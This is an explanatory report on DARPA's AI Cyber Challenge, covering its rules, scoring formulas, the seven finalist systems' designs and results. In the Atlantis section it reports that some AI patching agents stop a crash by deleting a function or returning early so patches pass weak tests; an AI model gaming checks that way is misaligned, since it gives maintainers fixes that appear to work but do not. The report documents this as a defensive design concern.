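# DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), 2023–2025, and what became of its systems

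## Why DARPA held the competition, and what the 2024 semifinal showed

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a prize competition that ran from August 2023 to August 2025. Each team built a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that, without human help, finds vulnerabilities in software, proves they are real and changes the source code to remove them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to crash a program, take it over or read its data. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, organised the competition, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a newer civilian agency, joined in 2024. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project, supported the two agencies.

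### Shared code, few maintainers

All the software in the competition came from open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, copy and change. Few organisations write all the software they run, and the products they buy often contain open-source code. A hospital's records system, for example, might rely on a database, a web server and libraries for reading images and documents, many of them open-source. Government Executive's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024) cites an analysis of more than 1,000 commercial code bases by the software company Synopsys. Over 96% contained open-source components, and 84% contained at least one known vulnerability. Open-source code also runs water systems, transport and emergency services, and volunteers often write it, according to DARPA's *AIxCC* page.

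A flaw in one shared library therefore reaches every product that includes the library. A water utility and an unrelated hospital can have the same flaw, and both must wait for the library's few maintainers to fix it and for their own vendors to pass on the fix. Hospitals are slow to install patches because they cannot switch their systems off. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of health, said they take an average of 491 days to patch, compared with 60 to 90 in most other industries (CyberScoop, *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*). Replacing the open-source parts is also impractical. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, told Government Executive that too many commercial products contain them.

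### How a machine finds and repairs a flaw

Suppose a small software library reads photographs that may include captions. Each file gives the caption's length, then its text. The library sets aside space for 100 characters but copies as many as the stated length specifies. This works for ordinary photographs, but a file with a stated length of 5,000 makes the program write far past the end of that space, over whatever the computer had stored next to it. This error, called a buffer overflow, may only crash the program, but in bad cases it lets an attacker take control.

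Fuzzing finds such flaws by running the library millions of times on automatically altered files. The fuzzer starts with sample photographs and keeps the altered versions that reach code no earlier file had reached. A library does not run on its own, so someone must first write a harness, a small program that passes each test file to the part under test. An overflow of a few bytes can have no visible effect, so the tester also compiles in a sanitizer, code that stops the run at the first out-of-bounds write and reports where it happened. The file that triggered the report is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), which anyone can run again to reproduce the failure.

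A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. In this example, a good patch would compare the stated length with the available space before copying. A bad patch might reject every photograph that has a caption, which would stop the PoV from working but also break captions. A semantically correct patch fixes the cause without changing the intended behaviour. Automatic tests can check this only in part, because the maintainers decide what the software is meant to do.

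By 2023, Google's OSS-Fuzz service was already finding bugs automatically by fuzzing over 1,000 open-source projects around the clock, but people still wrote most of the harnesses, sorted the reports and made the repairs. Sanitizers also work better for some languages than for others. In C, a write outside the buffer is always wrong, whereas Java prevents such writes and its typical flaws depend more on context. Team Atlanta, a competing team from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, gives the example of Jenkins, a server that builds and tests software. Jenkins is designed to run commands, so a sanitizer has to tell a legitimate command from one injected by an attacker.

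### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to language models

DARPA had tried full automation once before, in its Cyber Grand Challenge (2014–2016). In the final, seven machines spent eleven hours attacking one another's programs and defending their own. The programs were binaries, compiled code without the human-readable source, and ran on a simplified operating system made for the contest. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the organisers' data, calls AIxCC the earlier contest's spiritual successor, but with real open-source projects in place of the special binaries and with large language models allowed.

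Some members of Team Atlanta had competed in the earlier contest, and they remember its scoring as a problem. Systems that prioritized keeping their services available over fixing bugs tended to score higher. A system could also weaken many attacks by adding the same generic guard to every function, without locating the flaw. Such guards are little use to a maintainer, who needs the faulty line corrected.

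By 2023 language models could read and write source code, which made that kind of correction look feasible. Perri Adams, the first AIxCC programme manager, spoke of "automatically defending critical software at scale" in a statement quoted in ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Launches AI Cyber Challenge at Black Hat USA 2023* (2023). The competition also had a defensive motive. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, told Reuters that attackers were already using AI to find vulnerabilities faster (Siddiqui, *White House launches AI-based contest to secure government systems from hacks*).

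Team Atlanta expected language models to do best at static analysis, which means examining code without running it, and prepared for a contest in more than ten programming languages. But the rules required a system to submit a PoV for each flaw, and constructing an input that reaches a suspicious line and triggers the fault is far harder than spotting the line. A fuzzer that finds a flaw already has such an input. The team concluded that the PoV requirement discouraged using language models to find bugs, and shifted its effort towards fuzzing.

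### Launch, partners and prize money

The White House announced the competition on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America’s Critical Software* (2023), describes a qualifying round in spring 2024, a semifinal for up to 20 teams that August and a final for up to five a year later. In December 2023, DARPA merged the qualifying round into the semifinal and raised the number of finalists to seven (*AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes*, 2023).

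Teams could enter through the Open Track, which asked for a five-page technical plan, or the Small Business Track, which also offered $1 million each to as many as seven companies. In March 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven companies, which government judges had chosen partly for the feasibility and technical soundness of their designs. Four of them (Shellphish, Trail of Bits, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug) later reached the final, along with three teams that had not received the grant.

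ARPA-H joined the same month with $20 million, partly for prizes and partly to help bring the technology to medical devices and hospital systems. The AI companies mostly gave access to their products. For the semifinal, each team received $5,000 in language-model credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and credits for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per finalist. Microsoft and OpenSSF also lent experts. OpenSSF helped design realistic challenges and liaised between the organisers and open-source maintainers. *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI’s Potential in Securing Critical OSS* (Diecks, 2024) describes this role from inside the foundation.

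Published totals for the prize money differ but are consistent. At launch, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) gave $18.5 million, which matches five semifinal prizes of $2 million plus $8.5 million for the final ($4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million). Two more semifinal prizes raised the total to $22.5 million, and $7 million for small businesses brought it to the $29.5 million that DARPA announced. That total was set before ARPA-H joined and had not risen by August 2024, so ARPA-H's money presumably paid for prizes already promised and for the later transition work.

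In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste later put the prize pot at $30.5 million, but no combination of the announced prizes adds up to that. In August 2025 the agencies added $1.4 million to help finalists put their systems to use. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that this came on top of the $29.5 million, for a total of $30.9 million.

Counts of the entrants vary more widely. Zhang and colleagues give 42, and Woeste also reports 42 accepted submissions across the two tracks. Government Executive, citing a DARPA summary from the event, reports that 39 teams competed, and DARPA (2024) wrote of "nearly 40" systems. These figures are compatible if a few accepted teams never delivered a working system. CyberScoop gives a figure of 90 teams without explaining it, though it may count registrations. The better number for the field from which the finalists came is 42.

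### The semifinal of August 2024

DARPA held the semifinal at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The organisers had planted synthetic vulnerabilities in copies of five software projects. The Linux kernel, the web server Nginx and the database engine SQLite are written mainly in C, while Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents, are written in Java. Some of the flaws imitated known ones, and many were new.

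Every system worked on the same projects, with four hours and $100 of language-model calls for each, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025). The time limit was the same for the kernel, with about 20 million lines of code, and Tika, with about 200,000. Teams earned points for finding vulnerabilities and for patching them. Multipliers rewarded finding different kinds of vulnerability and penalised inaccurate submissions. To place in the top seven, a team had to find at least two vulnerabilities, in at least two classes.

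Together the systems found 22 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 15, 11 in C projects and four in Java. DARPA's announcement omitted the total number planted, but Andrew Carney, Adams's successor as programme manager, gave it as 59 a year later in his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. The systems therefore found 37% of the flaws and patched 25%. These figures pool the results of about 40 systems, counting a flaw as found if any system found it, so they are an upper limit on what any single system achieved. Patches took two hours on average, half the time allowed.

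Results varied by project. In *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, Wheeler (2024), an OpenSSF employee who had worked on the competition, noted that the systems found and fixed many of the flaws in Nginx but struggled with the kernel. DARPA counted discoveries in all five projects and patches in four; the kernel is very probably the one without a patch. Team Atlanta had put most of its engineering into the kernel and came away with the impression that no system had worked on it, but one had. In *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a member of 42-b3yond-6ug, a team from five universities, writes that only their team found a kernel flaw. The same team scored nothing on one or two other projects because build errors stopped its system before any analysis began. Some of the 37 missed flaws were therefore due to build errors, but the totals do not separate these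 from flaws the systems missed during analysis.

At least one patch, submitted by Team Atlanta's system, stopped a crash and passed the tests the team could see but failed the organisers' private tests of whether the program still worked as intended.

### The SQLite bug

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, also found a real-world bug that nobody had planted, in SQLite's text-search module. The module takes options in pairs, a name and then a value. One function read the value after each name without checking that there was one, so when a value was missing, the program read one place past the end of the list, got a null pointer and crashed. The team concedes in *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* that human researchers might call the bug trivial. It earned no points because only planted flaws counted.

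Atlantis took about 15 minutes, including building and testing, to produce a patch that returns an error when a value is missing. The team then gave the crash report and the function to two general-purpose models with a single simple prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's patch prevented the crash but still allowed the read past the end of the list. By the team's reading, GPT-4o's patch added the right check to only one of the two affected options. SQLite's own maintainers fixed the underlying cause by making the function reject any list with an odd number of entries. Their first version also added checks to two neighbouring functions that already had them, and they later removed the duplicates.

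Project Zero (2024), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, writes that the find inspired them to try their own AI agent, Big Sleep, on SQLite. Big Sleep found a more serious, exploitable memory flaw, which the maintainers fixed the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

### Seven finalists and two design faults

Seven teams won $2 million each and a place in the final: Team Atlanta, Shellphish, Trail of Bits, 42-b3yond-6ug, Theori, Lacrosse and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain. To accept the money and compete in the final, they had to agree to open-source their systems afterwards. Carney said the result confirmed DARPA's hypothesis that AI systems could patch vulnerabilities as well as find them. Wheeler was more cautious, saying that fixing even some problems automatically is a big win, "especially if false reports are rare".

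Zhang and colleagues identify two faults in the competition's design that the semifinal also exposed. One was that a team could score a patch only for a flaw that it had itself proved with a PoV. In the photograph example, a system might notice the missing length check and write the right comparison, but score nothing because its fuzzer never produced the oversized caption. This penalised systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. Because the total of 15 patches depended on finding flaws as well as fixing them, it probably understates how well the systems could fix them. In the final, the organisers judged each patch against the PoVs of all the teams.

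The other fault was that every project needed its own integration work. Team Atlanta recalls that the Linux kernel's harness took a packed block of data, Jenkins used a different type of harness, and a practice project used a shell script, until the organisers settled the formats in June 2024, two months before the event. Trail of Bits (2024), a New York security company that built its system in three months, writes that changing rules often forced it to redo parts of its work. This work did not improve a system's ability to find or fix flaws. For the final, the organisers dropped the kernel and adopted the OSS-Fuzz project format, which gave teams one way to build and test every project.

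## The rules of the 2025 final and how the seven systems worked

The scored round of the final began on 26 June 2025 and gave the systems about 143 hours to run. The teams had tested their systems in three unscored practice rounds since April. Once the scored round began, the organisers cut off the teams' access, so nobody could restart a crashed program or correct a setting. The systems could reach only the competition's server, approved commercial language models and whatever they needed to build the software under test.

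### The challenges and the budget

Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, 14 in C and ten in Java. The projects ranged from libexif, a 16,000-line library that reads the metadata in photographs, to Wireshark, a network analyser of 4.9 million lines. The challenges contained 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers knew about. The organisers wrote most of these by hand, modelling them on past flaws, so that the language models would not have seen them in training. A few were real flaws found while the organisers were preparing the challenges. Systems also earned points for real-world bugs, which they had not in the semifinal.

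Three of the projects serve health care. Dcm4che and Dicoogle handle medical images, and healthcare-data-harmonization converts patient records between formats. None of the three contained a planted flaw, so the systems could find or patch only real-world bugs in them. The final therefore tested the systems on medical software less than a reader might expect from the list of projects.

The final had 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. A full scan covers a whole code base, as a developer might want before a release. A delta scan covers one recent change, and only flaws that the change introduces or exposes count, though the faulty code may be old. In the photograph library, for example, the unsafe caption code might have sat unused for years until a change switched captions on. Systems had 12 hours for a full scan and six for a delta scan, with up to eight challenges open at once, according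 to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report on its own system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025).

Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on language models. The model budget was about $1,000 per scored challenge, ten times the semifinal's allowance. Submissions made after a system exhausted either budget did not count, so each system had to track its own spending.

### How a submission earned points

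Systems could make four kinds of submission.

| Submission | What the system sends | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | An input that reliably crashes the program through a harness | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes at least one vulnerability and passes the tests | 3 to 6 |
| SARIF judgement | A verdict on whether a code-analysis tool's warning, in the standard SARIF format, is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
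| Bundle | A statement of which PoV, patch and SARIF report belong to the same vulnerability | −7 to +7 |

The weights reflect how much of a developer's time each item saves. A patch is worth three times as much as a PoV because it fixes the problem that a PoV only demonstrates. A correct bundle saves the developer from having to match reports to fixes. A wrong one loses points because it sends the developer to the wrong fix. The range of −7 to +7 comes from Zhang and colleagues. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) gives a bundle half the combined value of its PoV and patch, plus up to three points for a SARIF link. Read literally, its formula sets the SARIF part to zero when a pairing is wrong, which would limit the loss to four points.

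The value of PoVs, patches and SARIF judgements fell linearly from 100% at the start to 50% at the deadline. The guide gives the multiplier as 0.5 + 0.5 × (time left ÷ total time). For a SARIF judgement, the clock started when the organisers sent the report.

Suppose a system is working on the photograph library in a six-hour delta scan. It submits a PoV after an hour and a half, when 75% of the time is left. The time multiplier is 0.875, so the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points. A correct patch after three hours earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points. Bundling the two adds half their sum, 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375.

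The accuracy multiplier then scales the total for that challenge. It is 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of counted submissions that are correct. With three correct submissions and no wrong ones, the system keeps all 9.375 points. If it had also sent three patches that fixed nothing, r would be 0.5, the multiplier 0.9375 and the score 8.79. Zhang and colleagues report penalties of 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%, which match the formula. At 90% accuracy, the penalty is 0.01%.

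The formula's fourth power deters floods of bad submissions but does little to discourage occasional guessing, because the first few mistakes barely lower the score. In the example, a single wrong patch would lose about 0.04 points, while a correct patch for another flaw at the same moment would earn 4.5, so a guess would be worth making even with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right. Ten wrong patches, however, would reduce the score by 35%.

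Some failures did not lower r. A duplicate PoV had no effect on accuracy, though the system earned the time value of its latest version. A patch that built correctly but failed the functional tests also did not lower accuracy, because developers routinely revise patches after a failed test. But a second patch for a flaw the system had already fixed counted as wrong.

To earn points, a patch had to stop every PoV for the flaw, whether it came from any of the teams or from the organisers. This rule corrected the semifinal's requirement that a system prove a flaw itself before patching it, and it also made patches harder to fake. In the photograph library, a patch might reject captions longer than 100 characters but accept a negative length, which the computer may later treat as a huge number. The patch would stop the system's own PoV, which uses a length of 5,000, but another team's PoV with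 a negative length would still crash the program, so the patch would earn nothing.

### Finding and proving a flaw

Each system built the challenge and ran many copies of a fuzzer in parallel. Random changes rarely produce a valid file in a strict format such as PDF, so many of a fuzzer's attempts fail at the first format check. Five of the seven systems had a language model read the harness, work out what input it expects and write better starting files, called seeds. The model usually wrote a short Python script to generate the file, which can calculate a checksum or length field that the model might get wrong if it wrote the bytes itself. In four systems, a model wrote inputs to get past conditions where the fuzzer was stuck. RoboDuck used model-written seeds only for this.

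Five systems also used models to prove flaws directly. In a typical design, a model reads the code, often with help from a static analysis tool, and lists places that look unsafe. A filtering step removes the less likely ones. An agent (a model that calls tools in a loop and acts on the results) then writes an input aimed at one of the remaining places and runs the program on it. If nothing crashes, the agent may check which code the run reached, inspect the program in a debugger and try again. In Atlantis, RoboDuck and Artiphishell, one agent found an input that reached the suspicious line, and another altered it to trigger the fault.

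The two methods helped each other. An agent might create a photograph file with a valid header and a valid caption but a stated length slightly too small to overflow the buffer. That file fails as a PoV but makes a good seed, because a fuzzer needs to change only a byte or two to trigger the overflow. All five systems passed such failed attempts to their fuzzers. Three also passed information from the fuzzers back to the agents, such as which code the fuzzers had covered.

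Before submitting a PoV, Atlantis reran it in a copy of the organisers' environment. In a delta scan, it also ran the PoV on the code from before the change, because a crash there would mean the change had not introduced the flaw. All seven systems filtered out PoVs that seemed to trigger a known flaw, mostly by comparing crash reports, and submitted the rest immediately.

### The patch loop

A patching agent starts with the crash report, which identifies the line where the program failed, but the mistake may be elsewhere. In the photograph library, for example, the crash happens in the copying function, but the missing check may belong in the function that reads the caption's length. Four systems had a separate step to find the cause before writing a patch.

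The system then applied the patch, rebuilt the program and reran the PoV. Every system but BugBuster also ran the project's own tests. If any step failed, the system sent the error back to the model for another attempt. Most systems tested a successful patch against more PoVs before submitting it, and Artiphishell also fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. Finally, the system had to remove duplicates. Four systems looked for the smallest set of patches that would stop all their known PoVs.

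RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse could also patch a suspected flaw without a PoV. This could earn points when a flaw was easy to see but hard to trigger, because another team's PoV might later confirm it. But the suspected flaw might not exist, and without a PoV the system could not check whether its patch worked. All three systems limited and delayed such patches. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse until the last 30 minutes. In a six-hour scan, Lacrosse's delay would have reduced a patch's value from 6 points to 3.25. Team Atlanta switched off its own version of this feature before the final to avoid accuracy penalties, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), an interview-based comparison of the teams published before the results.

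### Seven designs compared

The table follows Zhang and colleagues, who read the code that each team submitted. About half of the group belonged to Team Atlanta. The group sent its descriptions to all seven teams, and three teams confirmed them.

| Team | System | Guiding idea | Role of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta (Georgia Tech and partners) | Atlantis | Combine many independent methods and keep any that contributes something unique | Writes seeds and input generators, proves flaws directly and writes patches through eight agents |
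| Trail of Bits (company, New York) | Buttercup | Break the work into fixed workflows of small tasks | Mid-tier models write seeds, PoVs and patches where conventional tools fall short |
| Theori (company, Austin) | RoboDuck | Organise all the work around suspected bugs | Agents select, prove and repair suspected bugs with few fixed steps |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain (Texas A&M) | FuzzingBrain | Keep the architecture simple and try 23 different model strategies | Leads both discovery and patching, with ordinary fuzzing alongside |
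| Shellphish (Arizona State) | Artiphishell | Cover as many techniques as possible, using 53 components | Describes input formats for the fuzzers, proves flaws and writes patches |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (Northwestern and partners) | BugBuster | Prefer simple, stable tools and conventional fuzzing | Writes seeds and patches and judges SARIF reports, but does not write PoVs |
| Lacrosse (company, Minneapolis) | Lacrosse | Coordinate fuzzers and several models from a central task distributor | Writes seeds and patches and votes on suspected flaws; fuzzers produce the PoVs |

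FuzzingBrain relied on models most heavily. Models wrote over 90% of its code, and Trail of Bits estimates that they produced about 90% of its PoVs. Lacrosse, which relied on them least, grew out of a cyber reasoning system almost ten years old. In Artiphishell, a component called Grammar Guy used a model to write a grammar, a set of rules for producing valid inputs, and then revise it based on which code the fuzzer had not yet reached.

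BugBuster produced "super patches", which each fix several bugs. These avoid duplicates, but under DARPA's formula a patch earns at most six points however many flaws it fixes, so separate patches for separate flaws would earn more. Trail of Bits, however, admired the super patches and thought they turned the accuracy penalty into an advantage.

### Atlantis and its patching system

Atlantis started a separate manager program for each challenge, so that a failure in one would not stop the others. Each manager built the software, divided the budget and launched the other modules. One bug-finding module worked on both C and Java, and two more each specialised in one of those languages. Kim and colleagues planned to spend about three quarters of the model budget on finding bugs, a quarter on patching and 1% on SARIF reports.

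For C, Atlantis ran three fuzzers (LibAFL, AFL++ and libFuzzer), because each does well on different programs. The fuzzers shared any input that reached new code. For Java, Atlantis looked for calls to dangerous functions, such as one that runs a system command, and steered its search towards them. It was also the only system to use concolic execution, which records the conditions an input meets in a program, then uses a solver to calculate which bytes would make the program take a different path. A fuzzer could take years to guess an eight-byte value that the program checks for, but a solver can often work it out from the condition.

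Team Atlanta was also the only team to use a model it had fine-tuned itself, a version of Meta's Llama. Only the patching module used this model, to choose which parts of the code to read. Trail of Bits had instead understood from the interviews that the model specialised in analysing C.

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes that module in detail. Its eight agents included two public coding agents, Aider and SWE-agent. Several workers ran in parallel, each trying its agents one after another, and the module took the first patch that passed the checks. The order mattered because some agents worked fast but might stop a crash merely by deleting a function or returning early, which passes if the project has few tests. The team therefore had each worker start with the agents most likely to write correct patches. It also spread the workers across different model providers, so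 that one provider's rate limit would not stop them all.

PatchIsland used the patches themselves to detect duplicates. When a new crash arrived, the system reran the PoV on the versions it had already patched. If one of them no longer crashed, it treated the flaw as known and did no further work on it. When a new patch arrived, the system tested it against the PoVs that earlier patches had stopped. If the new patch stopped those too, it replaced the earlier one. This saves work when one mistake causes many different crashes, but it can favour an overly broad patch that mixes unrelated repairs.

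After the final, the team tested five of its agents on 92 vulnerabilities from the released challenges. With five attempts per vulnerability, the two best agents each produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 84, and all five agents together reached 87, only three more. The greater benefit of using several agents was probably reliability. During the final, one agent failed because its code-navigation server would not start, but the system still produced patches with the others.

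### Buttercup

Trail of Bits gave its models much less freedom. Its engineers broke the work into fixed steps and used conventional tools wherever those worked well. They believed a mid-tier model could handle a small, well-defined task. The company says Buttercup used only non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through a problem at length. These included Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

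Models wrote Python programs that produced seeds for standard fuzzers, especially for flaws that random changes rarely trigger. One example is path traversal, in which a file name such as "../../secret" leads a program out of the folder it should stay in. Another agent tried to write PoVs directly, without first listing suspected flaws. For patching, four agents worked in sequence. The first identified the cause, the second chose a repair strategy, and the third wrote the code. If an attempt failed, the fourth examined the failure and advised the others. Buttercup could test a patch against up to 15 PoVs for each sanitizer, which helped it catch repairs that blocked only one input.

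Buttercup's patches ranged from one line to more than 300, the longest in the competition. Trail of Bits (2025) takes the longest patch as a sign that Buttercup understood complex code, but length is weak evidence of that, and a maintainer would have to review every line.

### RoboDuck

Theori, a security company, built RoboDuck around a list of suspected bugs. Infer, a static analysis tool, produced thousands of candidates, most of them false alarms, and language models added more by reading the code. RoboDuck filtered the candidates using the probability that a model assigned to its own answer. An answer of "vulnerable" with 95% probability is stronger evidence of a bug than one with 55%. This method took less computation than asking for written explanations because the model generated far less text. Agents then investigated the most promising candidates.

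For each candidate flaw on its list, RoboDuck used a debugger and coverage data to try to reach the suspicious code and then trigger the fault. Theori (2025) says RoboDuck was the only finalist that could get all the way to a PoV without fuzzing, but Zhang and colleagues' reading of the code suggests that Atlantis, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell could also use models to get from a suspected flaw to a PoV. RoboDuck did differ in using its list for more of its other tasks. When a SARIF report arrived, RoboDuck looked for a matching candidate and judged the report false if there was none, but changed its verdict if evidence appeared later. When it found a PoV for a suspected flaw it had already patched, it bundled the PoV with the patch.

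The patching agent could query a second agent about the code instead of searching through every file. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes before submitting a patch without a PoV, and also required a good record on earlier patches. Trail of Bits reports that Theori used a mathematical model to set a limit of two such patches for each one backed by a PoV. Under DARPA's formula, if the system submitted a correct PoV, patch and bundle for one flaw and both speculative patches failed, its accuracy would be 60% and it would lose only 2.6% of its score on that challenge. This calculation holds only if the system recognises duplicates, because extra patches for the same flaw would lower accuracy further.

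## What the final's results show

DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on 8 August 2025. Team Atlanta won $4 million, with almost 80% more points than the runner-up. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The other four teams won no prize for the final. The table combines the scoreboard in Carney's slides with counts from Kim and colleagues.

| Team | Score | Flaws proved | Correct patches | Share of submissions correct | Spending |
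|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 | 89% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 | 44% | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 | 54% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 | 95% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 | 89% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 | 43% | $7,800 |

Each team's count of proved flaws is the number of its proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) that earned points, so the counts probably include a few real-world bugs. Team Atlanta, the winner, earned 307 of its 393 points from patches and bundles. 42-b3yond-6ug proved only two fewer flaws than Team Atlanta but came sixth because only three of its patches counted.

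No team earned more than ten points for judging SARIF warnings. The organisers sent out 13 warnings, five of them false. 42-b3yond-6ug judged ten correctly, the most of any team, but a system that accepted every warning would have got eight right.

Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Early reports give lower percentages because the organisers first counted 70 vulnerabilities and later corrected the total to 63. The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025) gives 77% as found, and Carney's slides give 61% as patched. A DARPA podcast also uses the total of 70.

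DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) includes the correction but still gives the patch rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 flaws patched were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found. This distinction affects the comparison with the semifinal, where the 25% patched was also a share of all planted flaws. As a share of flaws found, patching rose from 68% (15 of 22) to 80%, while discovery rose from 37% to 86% of planted flaws. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more flaws. Some of it came from easier conditions, since the final allowed more time and money and left out the Linux kernel.

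### What the $152 counts

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Axios called the figure a sharp discount on what security teams pay now, and an Infosecurity Magazine subheading gave it as "$152 Per Fix". In Carney's slides, however, it is the cost of one "task success", which could be a PoV, a patch, a SARIF judgement or a bundle, so one repaired flaw could count as several successes.

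Even with that definition, the figure is hard to reproduce. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, which at $152 each would pay for some 2,360 successes. But the submission counts in Zhang and colleagues add up to 590 without duplicates, and only about 430 of those were correct. Repeat submissions probably explain the gap. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 PoVs for a single flaw, and 118 of Atlantis's PoVs passed the automatic check although the organisers credited it with 43 flaws. Or the organisers may have divided only the $82,000 that teams spent on language models, which would give about 540 successes, closer to 430 but still too many.

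Total spending works out to about $6,600 for each distinct flaw found and $8,300 for each one patched. These figures are too high as estimates for a single system, because seven systems searched the same software and the total includes the cost of finding the same flaws more than once. Theori spent about $1,600 per correct patch and Team Atlanta about $3,300, including the cost of discovery and failed attempts but not of building the systems. Their figures are better guides than $152 for someone thinking of running such a system, but they still depend on how many flaws there are to find. Running Atlantis cost roughly $2,000 per challenge, and scanning a project with no reachable flaws would cost about the same.

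### Crashes and wrong submissions

Zhang and colleagues presented the most detailed analysis of the final at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They had the organisers' database of scores, logs and execution traces, the code of all the challenges and systems, and answers from every team. They were also judging their own work. Ten of the 21 authors belonged to the winner, Team Atlanta, including its leader, Taesoo Kim, who directed the study. Five came from two other finalists and six from Kudu Dynamics, which ran the competition. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta paid for the research. Several findings make Team Atlanta look less impressive, which is some reassurance about bias.

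One such finding is that stability accounts for most of the gap in scores. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, but Trail of Bits' score levelled off after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. The third phase included a Wireshark challenge with 47 harnesses that took up about 21 GB each once compiled, or about 1 TB in total. A system that did not manage its disk space could fill the disk and crash. Zhang and colleagues think this is the most likely reason both teams' scores levelled off, but they cannot confirm it because teams uploaded only some of their logs. Theori's logs show its system still working on first-phase challenges during the third phase, so it may not have been cleaning up finished work.

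Other failures have clearer causes. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory and never recovered, which left the team with 9.6 points. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission code cost it most of its patch points. Shellphish had several problems, including an incorrectly set language-model budget, and spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available. Atlantis did no analysis on any challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, though it kept signaling that it was running. POI contained seven of the 63 planted flaws.

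Hours before the deadline, Team Atlanta's engineers found a problem in a rule meant to stop Atlantis from patching harnesses. The rule recognised a harness by the word "fuzz" in its file path. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names in the practice rounds, so the team feared that Atlantis might refuse to patch anything in the final. None of the project names in the final turned out to contain "fuzz".

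This makes the ranking poor evidence about which design is best. A low score can mean a weak method or a good method on a machine that crashed, and the logs don't have enough detail to show which. Atlantis built much of its lead from the third phase onwards, when several rivals were failing on flaws that ordinary tools could handle. The same problem affects Trail of Bits' argument that language models are worth the money because the two top teams spent the most on them. Model spending does follow the ranking closely, but that may be partly because systems that stopped running also stopped incurring model costs.

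Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of penalties for wrong submissions. Before these accuracy penalties, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori lost 16.3 points to the penalties and Trail of Bits lost only 0.6, so Theori finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million less. Only 20 of Theori's 63 counted patches were correct. On its blog, Team Atlanta calculated a 9.6% loss for Theori by applying the accuracy formula to its overall accuracy of 44.4%. The actual loss was 7.2%, because the organisers applied the formula to each challenge separately and Theori's errors were concentrated in a few of them.

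### How far simple tools would have gone

To distinguish hard flaws from easy ones the systems had mishandled, Zhang and colleagues tried simple tools on all 63 in a laboratory. For discovery, they ran a conventional fuzzer, without a language model, in parallel on 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness. For repair, they used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent taken from Atlantis. Each repair agent received a working PoV and the crash report and could produce up to nine patches per flaw. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final. The researchers ran each test three times and counted a flaw as solved if any run solved it.

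The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs often require structured input such as XML, and OSS-Fuzz supplies poorer starting files for them. Many of the Java flaws also make a program hang or run out of memory, which slows the fuzzer. The organisers deliberately made some of the C flaws easy, planting them in Wireshark, shadowsocks and systemd to test patching and the handling of duplicates.

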